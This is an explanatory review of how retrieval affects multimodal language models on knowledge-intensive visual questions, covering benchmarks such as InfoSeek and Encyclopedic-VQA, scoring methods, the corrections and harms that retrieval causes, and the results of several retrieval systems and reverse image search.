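# Does retrieval improve multimodal language models on knowledge-intensive visual questions, and where does it fail?

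## Questions about things in photographs, and what retrieval adds

Visual question answering is the task of answering, in words, a question about an image. Often the image is enough, as when the question is how many people are on the steps or what colour the roof is. Other questions need a fact that the image doesn't show, such as who designed the building or whether the plant beside it is poisonous. Researchers call these knowledge-intensive visual questions.

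Multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text, can answer these questions in two ways. A closed-book model uses only the image, the question and its parametric knowledge, meaning the facts stored in its weights during training. With retrieval augmentation, software also fetches web pages, encyclopedia articles or similar images and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval usually raises average accuracy, but the average does not show that the model now gets some questions wrong that it answered correctly without retrieval.

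### From the photograph to the answer

In *Reverse Image Retrieval Cues Parametric Memory in Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Moor and Leskovec (2024) pair a photograph of Bouzov Castle with the question "What country does this building belong to?" Reaching the answer, the Czech Republic, takes four steps.

1. **Find the target.** The system has to work out which part of the image "this building" refers to. This is visual grounding. A castle that fills the frame makes it trivial, but a street does not. Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2026), in *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics*, have a photograph in which "this car" could mean more than one vehicle, and the person asking meant the grey one on the right.
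2. **Name the entity.** An entity is a particular thing with a name of its own: a building, a species, a dish, a car model. "A castle" won't do here, because the world has thousands of them in dozens of countries.
3. **Fetch the fact.** Bouzov Castle stands in the Olomouc Region of the Czech Republic.
4. **Write the answer.** For Bouzov this means copying out a country. Other questions call for a comparison or some arithmetic on the fact.

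Oh and colleagues treat retrieval and generation as a single stage. Separating them is useful because a system can retrieve the right article and still take the wrong sentence from it.

A closed-book model does all of this in one pass, and its output doesn't show which step failed. It may also skip some of the four steps. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, point out that a model can answer a geographical question without knowing what the thing is, if the picture holds other clues. Those clues could well mislead a model about Bouzov. The Teutonic Order rebuilt the castle between 1895 and 1910 in a neo-Gothic style, to the plans of a Munich architect, so a model guessing from its appearance might place it in Germany.

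A model can use retrieval at any of the first three steps, and different tools help with different steps. Reverse image search takes the photograph as the query and returns similar photographs with their titles, so it mostly helps with naming what is pictured. Xu and his co-authors gave the model a screenshot of Google's results page. In a sample they checked by hand, 99% of the pages did not contain the answer. The model read a name off the screenshot and supplied the country from its own weights.

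Text search helps with the fetching step, but a person or another component must name the castle first, because the query "What country does this building belong to?" doesn't identify it. Encyclopedia lookup can also start from a name, but many systems instead compare the photograph with the encyclopedia's pictures and take the article whose picture matches best. This combines naming and fetching, but a near miss returns an accurate article about a different castle. Cropping the image to the target before an image search is the one common aid to the grounding step.

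### InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA

Most of the experiments run on two datasets, both from 2023 and both from teams at Google.

Chen and colleagues built InfoSeek in two parts. For the smaller part, which has 8,931 questions, annotators saw pictures of an entity, a description of about 15 words and the section titles of its Wikipedia article, and wrote three to five questions they were curious about. Because they had not read the article, they could not write questions around an answer they already knew. Other annotators looked for the shortest adequate answer in the article. The larger part came from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples (this bridge, designer, Thomas Telford). Annotators wrote question templates for 300 kinds of relation, and a program filled them in, which produced 1.35 million combinations of image, question and answer.

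*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) asks questions about images from two collections, one of species and one of landmarks. Annotators used Wikipedia to answer some questions written from templates. A program generated most of the others from sentences in articles, and people then checked them. About 22,000 are two-hop questions, which need two articles. One asks for the population size of the main competitor for food of "this animal", so the system has to identify the animal, learn that its competitor is the spotted hyena, and look up hyenas. For every answer, the dataset records the section of the article that supports it.

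| | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and answer combinations | 1.35 million from templates, 8,931 written by people | 1.04 million, from 221,000 question-answer pairs |
| Entities | about 11,500 | about 16,700 |
| Kinds of entity | landmarks, animals, plants, food, cars, aircraft, sports and others | plant and animal species, landmarks |
| Encyclopedia to search | usually 100,000 Wikipedia articles | 2 million Wikipedia articles |
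| Usual scoring | exact match, with tolerance for dates and numbers | a trained matching model |

Searching only 100,000 articles is a convention. *ReAG* (2025), a paper on one such system, notes that InfoSeek comes with a knowledge base of about 6 million entities. Searching a sixtieth of that is easier.

A question belongs in such a dataset only if it can't be answered from common knowledge about the type of thing pictured or from wording that gives the entity away. An older dataset, OK-VQA, asks on what days one might most commonly go to a building, and the answer is Sunday for any church. Chen and colleagues found that 29.2% of OK-VQA questions needed knowledge that an average adult lacks, compared with 95.6% of InfoSeek questions. Another dataset, ViQuAE, asks "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?", which can be answered without the picture. Given only the text, Google's language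 model PaLM scored 31.5% on ViQuAE and 5.6% on InfoSeek's human-written questions.

Mensink and colleagues try to block the second shortcut by referring to each question's subject by type, such as "this monastery" or "this reptile", so that the text alone fits hundreds of entities. A text-only model still answered 19.7% of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions correctly, partly through sensible guesses (asked what a reptile eats, it answered insects). Closed-book scores on that dataset therefore reflect a good deal of luck.

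Both datasets also have faults that affect any measurement of retrieval. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, used a language model to check each official answer against the article that should support it. The article did not support about 22% of InfoSeek answers, compared with 1% in Encyclopedic-VQA. InfoSeek's answers come from Wikidata but the text to search comes from Wikipedia, and the two do not always agree. Chen and colleagues had filtered for this, and found the answer in the article for 97% of a sample of 200. However, their filter mostly looked for a matching string or number, and a number can appear in an article for an unrelated reason, which may explain part of the difference between the two findings.

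An answer missing from the supplied articles hurts retrieval more than closed-book answering. The model may have learned the Wikidata figure in training, but it cannot find the figure by searching the articles. InfoSeek therefore probably understates what retrieval can do.

The same audit found that 47% of InfoSeek questions and 59% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions were ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or diameter. Nearly every photograph shows one dominant entity, so neither dataset tests visual grounding well.

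### Scoring an answer

Exact match counts a model's answer as right only if its text equals one of the reference answers. InfoSeek loosens this by listing several accepted forms ("USA", "U.S.") and allowing years to be off by one and numbers by 10% either way. Exact match is easy to run and repeatable, but it rejects many good answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that read "Air France" off a jet and was marked wrong because the reference was "Airfrance". The paper covers other datasets, which test reading text in images, and on some of them up to half of the answers marked wrong were acceptable. Numbers and dates were least affected.

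Mensink and colleagues had an expert judge answers to their own questions, then compared automatic scoring with the expert's judgments. Exact match agreed with the expert in 68% of cases, and in every disagreement it rejected an answer the expert had accepted. They chose BEM, a small model trained to decide whether two answers to a question mean the same thing, which agreed with the expert in 96% of cases.

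Newer evaluations often give a large language model the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask it to judge whether the answer is correct. These verdicts usually match people's. Xu's team found 6 disagreements in 198 verdicts. In *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark with free-form answers, GPT-5.4 as judge agreed with people 93% of the time, while exact match agreed with them 52% of the time, which is about chance.

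In the set-up that Ye and colleagues describe as standard, the judge never sees the image, so it accepts any mistake in the reference answer. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) attributes most disagreements between the judge and people to superficial keyword matching or too much leniency. Neither method can distinguish a model that recognised Bouzov from one that guessed a central European country and happened to be right.

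The choice of scoring method can change accuracy by about 15 points. Xu's team scored the same GPT-4o answers to 150 food questions with a judge and with a rule that looks for the reference string anywhere in the answer. Accuracy was 54.67% with the judge and 39.33% with the rule. Papers still use different methods. *Learning to Search* (2026) scores InfoSeek by exact match, while *MMSearch-R1* (2025) uses GPT-4o as judge, so their percentages on that dataset are not comparable.

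### Corrections, harms and net gain

Suppose a model answers the same questions twice, closed-book and with retrieval. A correction is a question that goes from wrong to right. A harm is one that goes from right to wrong. With *c* corrections and *h* harms among *n* questions,

net gain = 100 × (*c* − *h*) / *n* percentage points.

This equals the difference between the two accuracies, since questions that stay right or stay wrong cancel out. The counts themselves hold more than the difference does. Here is an invented test of 100 questions, half about buildings and half about dishes:

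| | Questions | Right closed-book | Corrections | Harms | Right with retrieval | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 50 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 28 | +36 points |
| Dishes | 50 | 30 | 5 | 13 | 22 | −16 points |
| All | 100 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 50 | +10 points |

Retrieval helps overall, raising accuracy from 40% to 50%, but it also makes 15 of the 40 originally right answers wrong. Someone who asks only about food would do better without it. A different system with 10 corrections and no harms would also reach 50%. A model that searched only when searching helped would keep its 40 right answers and add the 25 corrections, for a maximum of 65%.

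Some flips are unrelated to what the retriever found. When Ye and colleagues made harmless changes to the wording of prompts, without retrieval, between 6% and 23% of question-level outcomes changed. If chance flips are about equally common in both directions, they inflate the counts of both corrections and harms but leave the net gain roughly unchanged. A careful study would run the closed-book condition twice, with slightly different prompts, to measure how many corrections and harms occur without retrieval.

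Gains can also be measured in percentage points or relative to the starting score. GPT-4o with reverse image search went from 39.21% to 46.91% on InfoSeek questions, a gain of 7.70 points, or 19.6% in relative terms. On a separate test of naming snake species from photographs, it went from 5.33% to 12.33%, a gain of 7 points, or 131% in relative terms. The gains in points are nearly equal, but the relative gain is much larger on the snake test because the model started from a lower score. Net gains below are therefore always in percentage points.

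### Oracles, recall and the long tail

To find which step limits a system, researchers use an oracle condition, which supplies the correct result of one step, such as the entity name, article or image region. The rise in accuracy is the most that improving that step alone could add. For the castle, Xu and colleagues replace the photograph with the sentence "Imagine that you are presented with an image of Bouzov Castle", followed by the question. Mensink and colleagues supply the entity name, then the whole article, then only the section with the answer. Oh and colleagues drew boxes around the targets by hand, which gives an oracle for grounding.

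Xu's name oracle removes the image as well as adding the name. A model that handles text better than pictures would improve for that reason too, so some of the rise may have little to do with recognising castles.

Recall@k measures the performance of the retriever, the component that ranks documents or images for a query. It is the share of questions for which a correct item is among the first *k* results. If the Bouzov article comes fourth, the question counts towards recall@5 but not recall@1. With one widely used image matcher, Ma and colleagues measured a recall@1 of 43.5% and a recall@20 of 75.8% on InfoSeek, and 13.4% and 48.9% on Encyclopedic-VQA, where there were twenty times as many articles to search. Raising *k* never lowers recall, but at *k* = 20 the model may have to find one right article among nineteen wrong ones. A hit usually means only that the right entity's article was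 retrieved, and the sentence with the answer may be missing from it, as the InfoSeek audit found.

Bouzov is much less famous than the Eiffel Tower, and many of the entities in these datasets are more obscure still. A long-tail entity is one that appears on few web pages or in few training images. Nobody can count a commercial model's training images, so researchers use other measures of how well known an entity is. Chen and colleagues and Oh and colleagues use Wikipedia page views, and Xu's team uses the number of Google results. These measures can give different results for the same castle, since page views reflect readership and are a poor guide to how many photographs exist. The usual argument for retrieval is strongest for long-tail entities, because the model learned little about them in training. But an image search also has little to match against when few photographs of an entity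 are online, and Chen and colleagues found that their closed-book model beat the systems with an encyclopedia on the least-viewed entities, especially on questions of geography.

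## Encyclopedia articles as the source

An encyclopedia raises accuracy only if the system finds the right article and the model takes the right fact from it. Mensink and colleagues (2023) measured these two steps separately on the Encyclopedic-VQA questions that a single article can answer. Their models are old now, but later papers still use the same comparison of closed-book, retrieved and oracle scores.

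### What the right article is worth

The researchers tested three models. PaLI, a multimodal model with 17 billion parameters, received the photograph and the question. PaLM 2 and GPT-3 could not take images, so they received only the question, such as "Who founded this monastery?" The researchers then gave the models more help in stages.

| Added to the question | PaLI | PaLM | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
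| Nothing (closed-book) | 13.0% | 19.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct entity name | 16.7% | 31.0% | 26.9% |
| Correct article | 29.7% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| Section that holds the answer | 48.8% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| Article found through Google Lens | 21.4% | 48.0% | 44.9% |
| Section chosen from that article | 28.1% | 48.8% | 44.6% |

PaLI's training data included Wikipedia, and PaLI had the highest score on the older OK-VQA dataset (64.5%), but on this dataset it did worse than two models that were not given the image.

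In 2023, language models such as PaLM lost more points from missing facts than from missing names. Giving PaLM the entity's correct name raised its score by only 11.3 points, and adding the article raised it by another 47.4. Even with "Horezu Monastery" in the prompt, PaLM usually couldn't name the founder.

PaLI had trouble reading the source text, getting more than half the questions wrong even when its input included the correct section. For example, when asked what a church was fitted with in 1914, it answered "steeple", but the answer in the section was electricity.

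PaLM's 87% is probably close to the highest achievable score. Mensink's team gave experts 100 of the questions, each with the correct article. Three experts answered each question, and their majority answer matched the official one 86% of the time. Some of PaLM's remaining errors are therefore likely due to faults in the questions.

### When Google Lens found the wrong article

Google Lens compares a photograph with billions of images on the web and returns a name for the thing pictured. The researchers looked up that name among their 2 million Wikipedia articles. They then prompted PaLM with one section of the article at a time, asking whether it contained the answer, and kept the sections for which the output was yes.

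With those sections PaLM reached 48.8%, a net gain of 29.1 points. Lens led to the right section for 45.6% of the questions, and PaLM answered 82.3% of those correctly. On the rest it answered 20.7% correctly. The overall score is the weighted average of the two:

accuracy = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

Here *r* is the share of questions for which retrieval returns the right text, *p* is accuracy on those questions, and *q* is accuracy on the rest. For PaLM, 0.456 × 82.3 + 0.544 × 20.7 gives an expected overall accuracy of 48.8%.

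Almost the whole gain comes from the questions where Lens was right. On the others, PaLM scored about the same as it did closed-book on all the questions (19.7%), so wrong articles seem to have done little net damage. This evidence is limited because the questions Lens got wrong may have been easier or harder to guess than average. Wrong articles may also have spoiled some answers and corrected others in similar numbers, and the split doesn't separate these effects.

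Wrong articles could also do little harm to PaLM's accuracy. It had no access to the image, so its correct closed-book answers were recalled or guessed from the wording, and an article on a related reptile will often support the same guess about what reptiles eat. A multimodal model that recognises the animal can answer some questions correctly without retrieval, and a wrong article can make those answers wrong.

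Lens ranked the right article first for 47.4% of questions and among the first five for 62.5%, so *r* could have been higher. If a perfect selector had chosen the right article whenever it was among those five, and *p* and *q* had stayed the same, PaLM would have reached about 59%. Two-hop questions were much harder. PaLM with Lens scored 22.8% on them, since one search on the photograph can't retrieve the second article.

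### Searching Wikipedia directly

Later systems mostly do without Lens and search a fixed copy of Wikipedia themselves. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. **Embed the photograph.** An image encoder turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. The most common encoder is CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and a fitting text similar vectors.
2. **Compare it with the articles.** The system has already computed a vector for each article's title, summary or main picture. It multiplies the vectors together number by number, adds up the products, and takes the *k* articles with the highest totals.
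3. **Choose passages.** It cuts those articles into chunks, and a text-matching model ranks the chunks by similarity to the question.
4. **Rerank.** Some systems add a slower model that re-sorts the passages using both the photograph and the question.
5. **Answer.** The multimodal model receives the photograph, the question and the best passages.

Most of the loss occurs in the second step. When Mensink's team matched photographs to article text with CLIP, the right article came first for 3.3% of questions, compared with 47.4% for Lens. They point out that Lens searches billions of web photographs, so it is more likely to find one that resembles the query.

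*Wiki-LLaVA* (Caffagni, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind, built around LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on each dataset, used CLIP to match photographs to article titles, and varied how much text the model received. The Encyclopedic-VQA scores below exclude two-hop questions.

| Text supplied | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
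|---|---|---|
| None, after fine-tuning | 28.5% | 17.9% |
| 1 passage from the best-matching article | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| 3 passages from the best-matching article | 20.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 passage from each of the top 3 articles | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| 1 passage from the correct article | 37.2% | 41.1% |
| 3 passages from the correct article | 38.6% | 51.5% |

Retrieval lowered the model's score on Encyclopedic-VQA. CLIP ranked the right article first only 3.3% of the time, so the score is almost entirely *q*, the accuracy when the retrieved article is wrong, which here is below the closed-book score. One wrong passage lowered the score by 2.1 points, and three lowered it by 8.2. On InfoSeek, where CLIP was right 36.9% of the time, retrieval raised the same system's score by 7.4 to 11.0 points.

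Caffagni and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the encyclopedia, which has 2 million articles for one dataset and 100,000 for the other. Size surely matters, but the two datasets also cover different subjects, and nobody in this comparison tested the same questions with both sizes.

Even with the correct article, the model reached only about 40% on Encyclopedic-VQA, so a better retriever alone could not have brought it near PaLM's 87%. Fine-tuning without retrieval had already raised LLaVA-1.5 from 16.9% to 28.5% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 9.5% to 17.9% on InfoSeek, but part of what looks like knowledge may be practice with the datasets' typical answers. Later papers tend to list Wiki-LLaVA at 20.3%, its score with three passages, which understates its best result.

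### Checking each passage before answering

Two systems from 2024 try to limit the damage from wrong text by having the model judge each passage first.

*Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) presents ReflectiVA, a version of LLaVA with an 8-billion-parameter language model and four marker words added to its vocabulary. The model uses two of these words to mark whether a question needs retrieval and the other two to mark whether a passage is relevant. The system fetches five articles, the model marks every passage, and only those marked relevant go into the final prompt.

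GPT-4 labelled passages as useful or not, and these labels were used to train a first model. That model then labelled a much larger set of passages to train the final model, which learned from relevant passages, irrelevant passages from the correct article, and passages from a wrong article that matched the photograph well.

ReflectiVA scored 35.5% on single-article Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 40.1% on InfoSeek. With retrieval blocked, the same model scored 21.3% and 16.4%. With retrieval but two random passages from each of the five articles in place of the relevance check, it scored 23.6% and 31.4%. On Encyclopedic-VQA, retrieval without selection therefore added about 2 points, and selection added about 12 more. Adding a separate reranker raised the Encyclopedic-VQA score to 40.6%.

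Ranking passages by text similarity did not work as a substitute for the check. With the two passages that best matched the question, ReflectiVA scored 29.9% on InfoSeek, slightly below its score with randomly selected passages, though the random selection supplied more text.

Even with the correct article, accuracy depends on how well the model uses it. Given the full correct article, an 8-billion-parameter language model without vision answered 73.6% of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions, while LLaVA built on that same language model answered 54.1%. Adding vision seems to have made the model worse at using the text. On InfoSeek, LLaVA scored 18.8% with the full correct article, while ReflectiVA, which selected passages from it, scored 57.6%. Some of that gap may come from answer format, since InfoSeek's exact-match scoring penalizes models that weren't trained to give its short answers.

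*mR²AG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses similar markers, but its model, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, reads one paragraph at a time and writes a separate candidate answer for each paragraph it marks relevant. The system then ranks the candidates by the product of three numbers: how well the article matched the photograph, the probability the model gave to "relevant", and the probability of the answer itself. This ranking scored 40.2% on InfoSeek, compared with 32.7% for picking a candidate at random. The method takes about 39 model calls and 3 seconds per question, compared with a quarter of a second closed-book.

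On Encyclopedic-VQA's single-article questions, mR²AG scored 55.9% using articles found with Google Lens, compared with 48.8% for PaLM with Lens. ReflectiVA's 35.5% isn't comparable with mR²AG's score because ReflectiVA had to search Wikipedia itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o. Articles from Lens raised its score from 27.3% to 49.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA, but only from 31.7% to 34.8% on InfoSeek. On InfoSeek, GPT-4o received just the summary of the single best-matching article, which is unlikely to contain many of the facts the questions ask for. It scored 57.2% when given the correct entry, so the small gain is due more to the crude retrieval than to GPT-4o. Scores were lower on the questions that people wrote for InfoSeek. Retrieval raised GPT-4o from 20.8% to 24.5% on these, and mR²AG scored 28.8%, compared with 12.0% for a LLaVA fine-tuned without retrieval.

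### Why more articles do not always help

Fetching more articles can only raise recall, but fetching twenty and leaving the model to sort through them may not work well. Both teams tried this, and recall@k is in brackets where they measured it.

| Articles fetched | ReflectiVA, Encyclopedic-VQA | ReflectiVA, InfoSeek | mR²AG, InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% (15.6%) | 40.8% (56.1%) | 29.7% (38.0%) |
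| 5 | 35.5% (36.1%) | 40.1% (77.6%) | 40.2% (58.6%) |
| 10 | 36.0% | 37.1% | 40.5% (65.0%) |
| 20 | 35.7% (49.8%) | 30.9% (86.4%) | 40.4% (70.6%) |

For ReflectiVA on InfoSeek, going from one article to twenty brought in the right article for another 30% of the questions, but accuracy fell by 10 points. In the formula, *r* rose more slowly than *p* fell.

The wording of the questions explains much of this. A question may ask how long "this bird" lives without naming the bird. If the system retrieves twenty articles on birds, many of them will give a lifespan, and the text matcher has no basis for choosing between them. Only the photograph can identify the bird. But the system chose these articles because they matched the photograph, so the wrong ones are likely to be about similar-looking birds. Each extra article therefore usually adds only another plausible wrong answer.

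Whether a larger *k* helps therefore depends on how often the first match is right. On InfoSeek, ReflectiVA's first article was right more than half the time, and further articles mostly added competing articles. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the first article was right only 15.6% of the time, and retrieving five articles instead of one more than doubled how often the right one was included. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points and then levelled off, although recall kept rising.

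mR²AG held steady at twenty articles where ReflectiVA dropped. A likely reason is that ReflectiVA puts all the passages it marked relevant into one prompt, while mR²AG answers from each paragraph separately and counts the article's match to the photograph in the final ranking, so that a paragraph from the fifteenth article rarely wins. The two systems also use different image encoders, so this is a guess. Length does some harm by itself. When Zhang's team gave mR²AG the same five articles as full texts instead of paragraphs, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 37.2%.

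### Better retrievers, and the highest scores

Comparing the photograph with a title ignores the question until a later step. In *Recurrence Meets Transformers for Universal Multimodal Retrieval*, Caffagni, Sarto and colleagues (2025) built a retriever called ReT-2 that encodes the photograph and question together as one vector, does the same for each passage with its picture, and returns the closest passages. To preserve fine visual detail that the last layer tends to lose, ReT-2 builds each vector from features in an early, a middle and a late layer of the image and text encoders. It merges these features in turn, with learned gates that set how much of each to keep.

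Their most useful experiment for this question changed only the retriever. The answering model was always Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model with no extra training for the task, and it received three passages.

| Retriever | Encyclopedic-VQA, one-article questions | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 18.3% |
| CLIP | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| UniIR | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| PreFLMR | 34.4% | 16.8% |
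| ReT-2 | 33.5% | 26.4% |

Passages retrieved with CLIP barely changed scores. PreFLMR, which had a separate training stage on Encyclopedic-VQA, raised the score on that dataset by 14.6 points but lowered it by 1.5 on InfoSeek. UniIR raised the InfoSeek score and lowered the Encyclopedic-VQA score. ReT-2 raised both, by 13.7 points on Encyclopedic-VQA and 8.1 on InfoSeek. A retriever that helps on one dataset may not help on another, which is a good reason to distrust a gain reported on only one.

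Caffagni and colleagues also compared fine-tuned systems that search Wikipedia themselves, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. ReAG, which fetches twenty articles and uses a second language model to discard irrelevant passages, scored highest. Its 7-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen2.5-VL, reached 47.0% on Encyclopedic-VQA as a whole (44.9% on one-article questions) and 47.2% on InfoSeek. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.7% and 18.3% on the two benchmarks.

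Those gaps of 27.3 and 28.9 points overestimate what retrieval adds, because ReAG was trained on the datasets and the closed-book Qwen was not. Except in the ReAG rows, each closed-book score below comes from a model with training comparable to the retrieval system's. GPT-4o had no task training in either condition.

| System | Dataset | Closed-book | With retrieval | Net gain, points | With the correct article |
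|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-LLaVA, 1 passage | Encyclopedic-VQA | 23.3% | 21.8% | −1.5 | 34.7% |
| ReflectiVA | Encyclopedic-VQA | 21.3% | 35.5% | +14.2 | 75.2% |
| ReAG-7B | Encyclopedic-VQA | 19.8% | 44.9% | +25.1 | |
| GPT-4o with Lens | Encyclopedic-VQA | 27.3% | 49.2% | +21.9 | 87.3% |
| mR²AG with Lens | Encyclopedic-VQA | 22.8% | 55.9% | +33.1 | 88.2% |
| Wiki-LLaVA, 3 passages | InfoSeek | 17.9% | 28.9% | +11.0 | 51.5% |
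| GPT-4o, 1 summary | InfoSeek | 31.7% | 34.8% | +3.1 | 57.2% |
| mR²AG | InfoSeek | 21.9% | 40.2% | +18.3 | 60.0% |
| ReflectiVA | InfoSeek | 16.4% | 40.1% | +23.7 | 57.6% |
| ReAG-7B | InfoSeek | 18.3% | 47.2% | +28.9 | |

The Encyclopedic-VQA rows cover only one-article questions. Given the correct article, ReflectiVA, GPT-4o and mR²AG do far better on these than on InfoSeek, where none exceeds 60%. In an audit, Ma and colleagues found that about 22% of InfoSeek's answers are unsupported, which probably explains much of the gap.

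Even the best of these systems are still limited by how well they find the right article. When the ReT-2 team changed only the retriever in ReAG-7B, its Encyclopedic-VQA score ranged from 31.6% to 47.0%. The highest score came with EVA-CLIP, an encoder with 8 billion parameters. ReT-2, which is about a sixteenth of that size, gave 44.7%.

### Well-known and obscure entities

None of these averages separates famous entities from obscure ones. *SnapNTell* (Qiu, Madotto and colleagues, 2024) does, using its own dataset of 7,568 entities in 22 categories, including landmarks, birds, food, cars, musical instruments and books. Each entity has ten photographs and ten questions. A language model drafted the questions from Wikipedia material, and three annotators corrected them. Some questions ask for a date or place, others for a plot, a procedure or a recommendation. The answers are full sentences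 that must name the entity, so guessing the right country isn't enough.

Their system uses more than Wikipedia articles. It crops the photograph to the relevant object, finds similar pictures in a collection drawn from Wikipedia, takes the object's name from their captions, and looks it up in a knowledge graph and on the web. A language model with 70 billion parameters then writes the answer. The researchers sorted entities by Wikipedia page views, sampled a tenth of them, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

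| Popularity | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Net gain | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24.4% | 27.1% | +2.7 points | +11.1% |
| Middle | 19.1% | 22.7% | +3.6 points | +18.8% |
| Low | 6.8% | 12.6% | +5.8 points | +85.3% |

Retrieval helped most on obscure entities by either measure, but even with retrieval, the model did worse on them than it did on famous entities without retrieval.

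This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that a closed-book model beat encyclopedia systems on the least-viewed entities, but differences in set-up could explain this. Chen's closed-book model could often guess a location from the scenery, whereas SnapNTell answers must name the entity. Web search can also find facts about entities that Wikipedia covers only briefly.

These numbers should be treated with caution because, in another comparison in the paper, Flamingo, a multimodal model running without retrieval, scores 32.17% on SnapNTell. That is higher than the retrieval system's score even on famous entities, so the two tests are very unlikely to have used the same questions and grading.

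Popularity also varies with the kind of entity, since celebrities draw by far the most page views per entry. Qiu and colleagues break accuracy down by popularity, which can't show whether retrieval helps as much with rare plants as with rare cars. For the 22 categories, they list the number of entities, including 753 landmarks, 489 plants, 271 foods and 208 cars. The animal counts need checking, because one list has 722 fish and the other has 722 reptiles.

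## Reverse image search with GPT-4 models

Systems that retrieve encyclopedia articles lose most of their points by picking the wrong article. In May 2024, Xu and colleagues instead gave multimodal models a screenshot of Google's reverse image search results for the photograph, without opening any of the linked pages. The GPT-4 models answered many more questions correctly than they did closed-book. These models are old now, but unlike the encyclopedia studies, this study counts how many answers the search results corrected and how many they made wrong for each kind of entity.

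### What the models received

Google's results page shows the submitted photograph large on the left and the top matches on the right as small pictures with titles. The model receives a screenshot of this page, a short explanation of its layout, the photograph on its own, and the question.

The researchers tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4V, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used 1,650 InfoSeek questions, 150 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. The scheme came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of GPT-4V on Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which sorted InfoSeek's validation questions by topic and kept only questions and entities that were not in the training set. A separate test used 300 photographs from SnakeCLEF, a dataset for identifying snake species.

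The equal-sized categories in this sample are easy to compare, but a different mix of questions would give a different overall gain. Food questions are 9% of the sample, while food pictures make up about 5% of InfoSeek, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Points gained

| Model | Closed-book | With search page | Net gain, points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 17.3% | 18.7% | +1.4 | +8.0% |
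| GPT-4V | 31.3% | 44.7% | +13.3 | +42.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.6% | 46.4% | +9.8 | +26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 46.9% | +7.7 | +19.6% |

The paper's abstract gives relative changes of 18–20% for GPT-4o and 37–43% for GPT-4V, with each range covering two scoring methods. GPT-4o's 7.7-percentage-point gain is equal to 127 more correct answers out of 1,650.

The researchers resampled the questions 1,000 times to estimate how much the scores depend on the choice of questions. GPT-4o's 95% interval was 36.7% to 41.3% closed-book and 44.6% to 49.3% with search, so its gain is unlikely to be chance. For Idefics2 the two intervals mostly overlap, and its 1.4-point gain may be chance.

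The GPT-4 models that scored higher without search gained less from it. Their overall scores were 8 points apart without search and within about 2 points of one another with it. The gap also narrowed within some categories. On plants, the models scored 8.0%, 12.0% and 12.7% closed-book, then 20.0%, 20.0% and 20.7% with search. Perhaps, once a model can read the search results, its score depends mostly on those results, which were presumably much the same for all three. If so, a stronger model would gain less from the same page and could even do worse with it. Three models from one company are weak evidence for this, but the food results below are consistent with it.

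### Places gained, food did not

For GPT-4o the researchers counted the answers that changed in each direction.

| Category (150 questions each) | Right closed-book | Corrections | Harms | Net gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 53 | 43 | 7 | +24.0 |
| Facilities | 61 | 41 | 5 | +24.0 |
| Locations | 54 | 27 | 3 | +16.0 |
| Plants | 19 | 17 | 5 | +8.0 |
| Other | 69 | 19 | 9 | +6.7 |
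| Sport | 95 | 14 | 7 | +4.7 |
| Vehicles | 98 | 17 | 12 | +3.3 |
| Organisations and companies | 34 | 8 | 3 | +3.3 |
| Objects | 32 | 13 | 10 | +2.0 |
| Animals | 50 | 15 | 15 | 0.0 |
| Food | 82 | 7 | 18 | −7.3 |
| All | 647 | 221 | 94 | +7.7 |

Buildings, facilities and locations account for 96 of the 127 extra right answers. Across the other eight categories, reverse image search corrected 110 answers and made 79 right answers wrong, a net gain of 2.6 points. The average gain of 7.7 points is therefore a poor estimate for almost every category.

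Buildings suit reverse image search because each one is unique and keeps its shape, people photograph it from the same few spots, and the titles of web pages about it usually contain its name. A plate of stew has none of these advantages. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the subjects are, since photos of dogs and dinners are common online while photos of a particular bridge or station are rarer.

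Search turned 94 of GPT-4o's 647 right answers wrong, about one in seven. The share was 22% for food (18 of 82), compared with 30% for animals and 31% for objects. Food still did badly because GPT-4o already had many right answers to lose there, and because search corrected only 7 of the 68 wrong ones, compared with 43 of 97 for buildings. In the same study, letting GPT-4o choose when to search did no better than searching every time.

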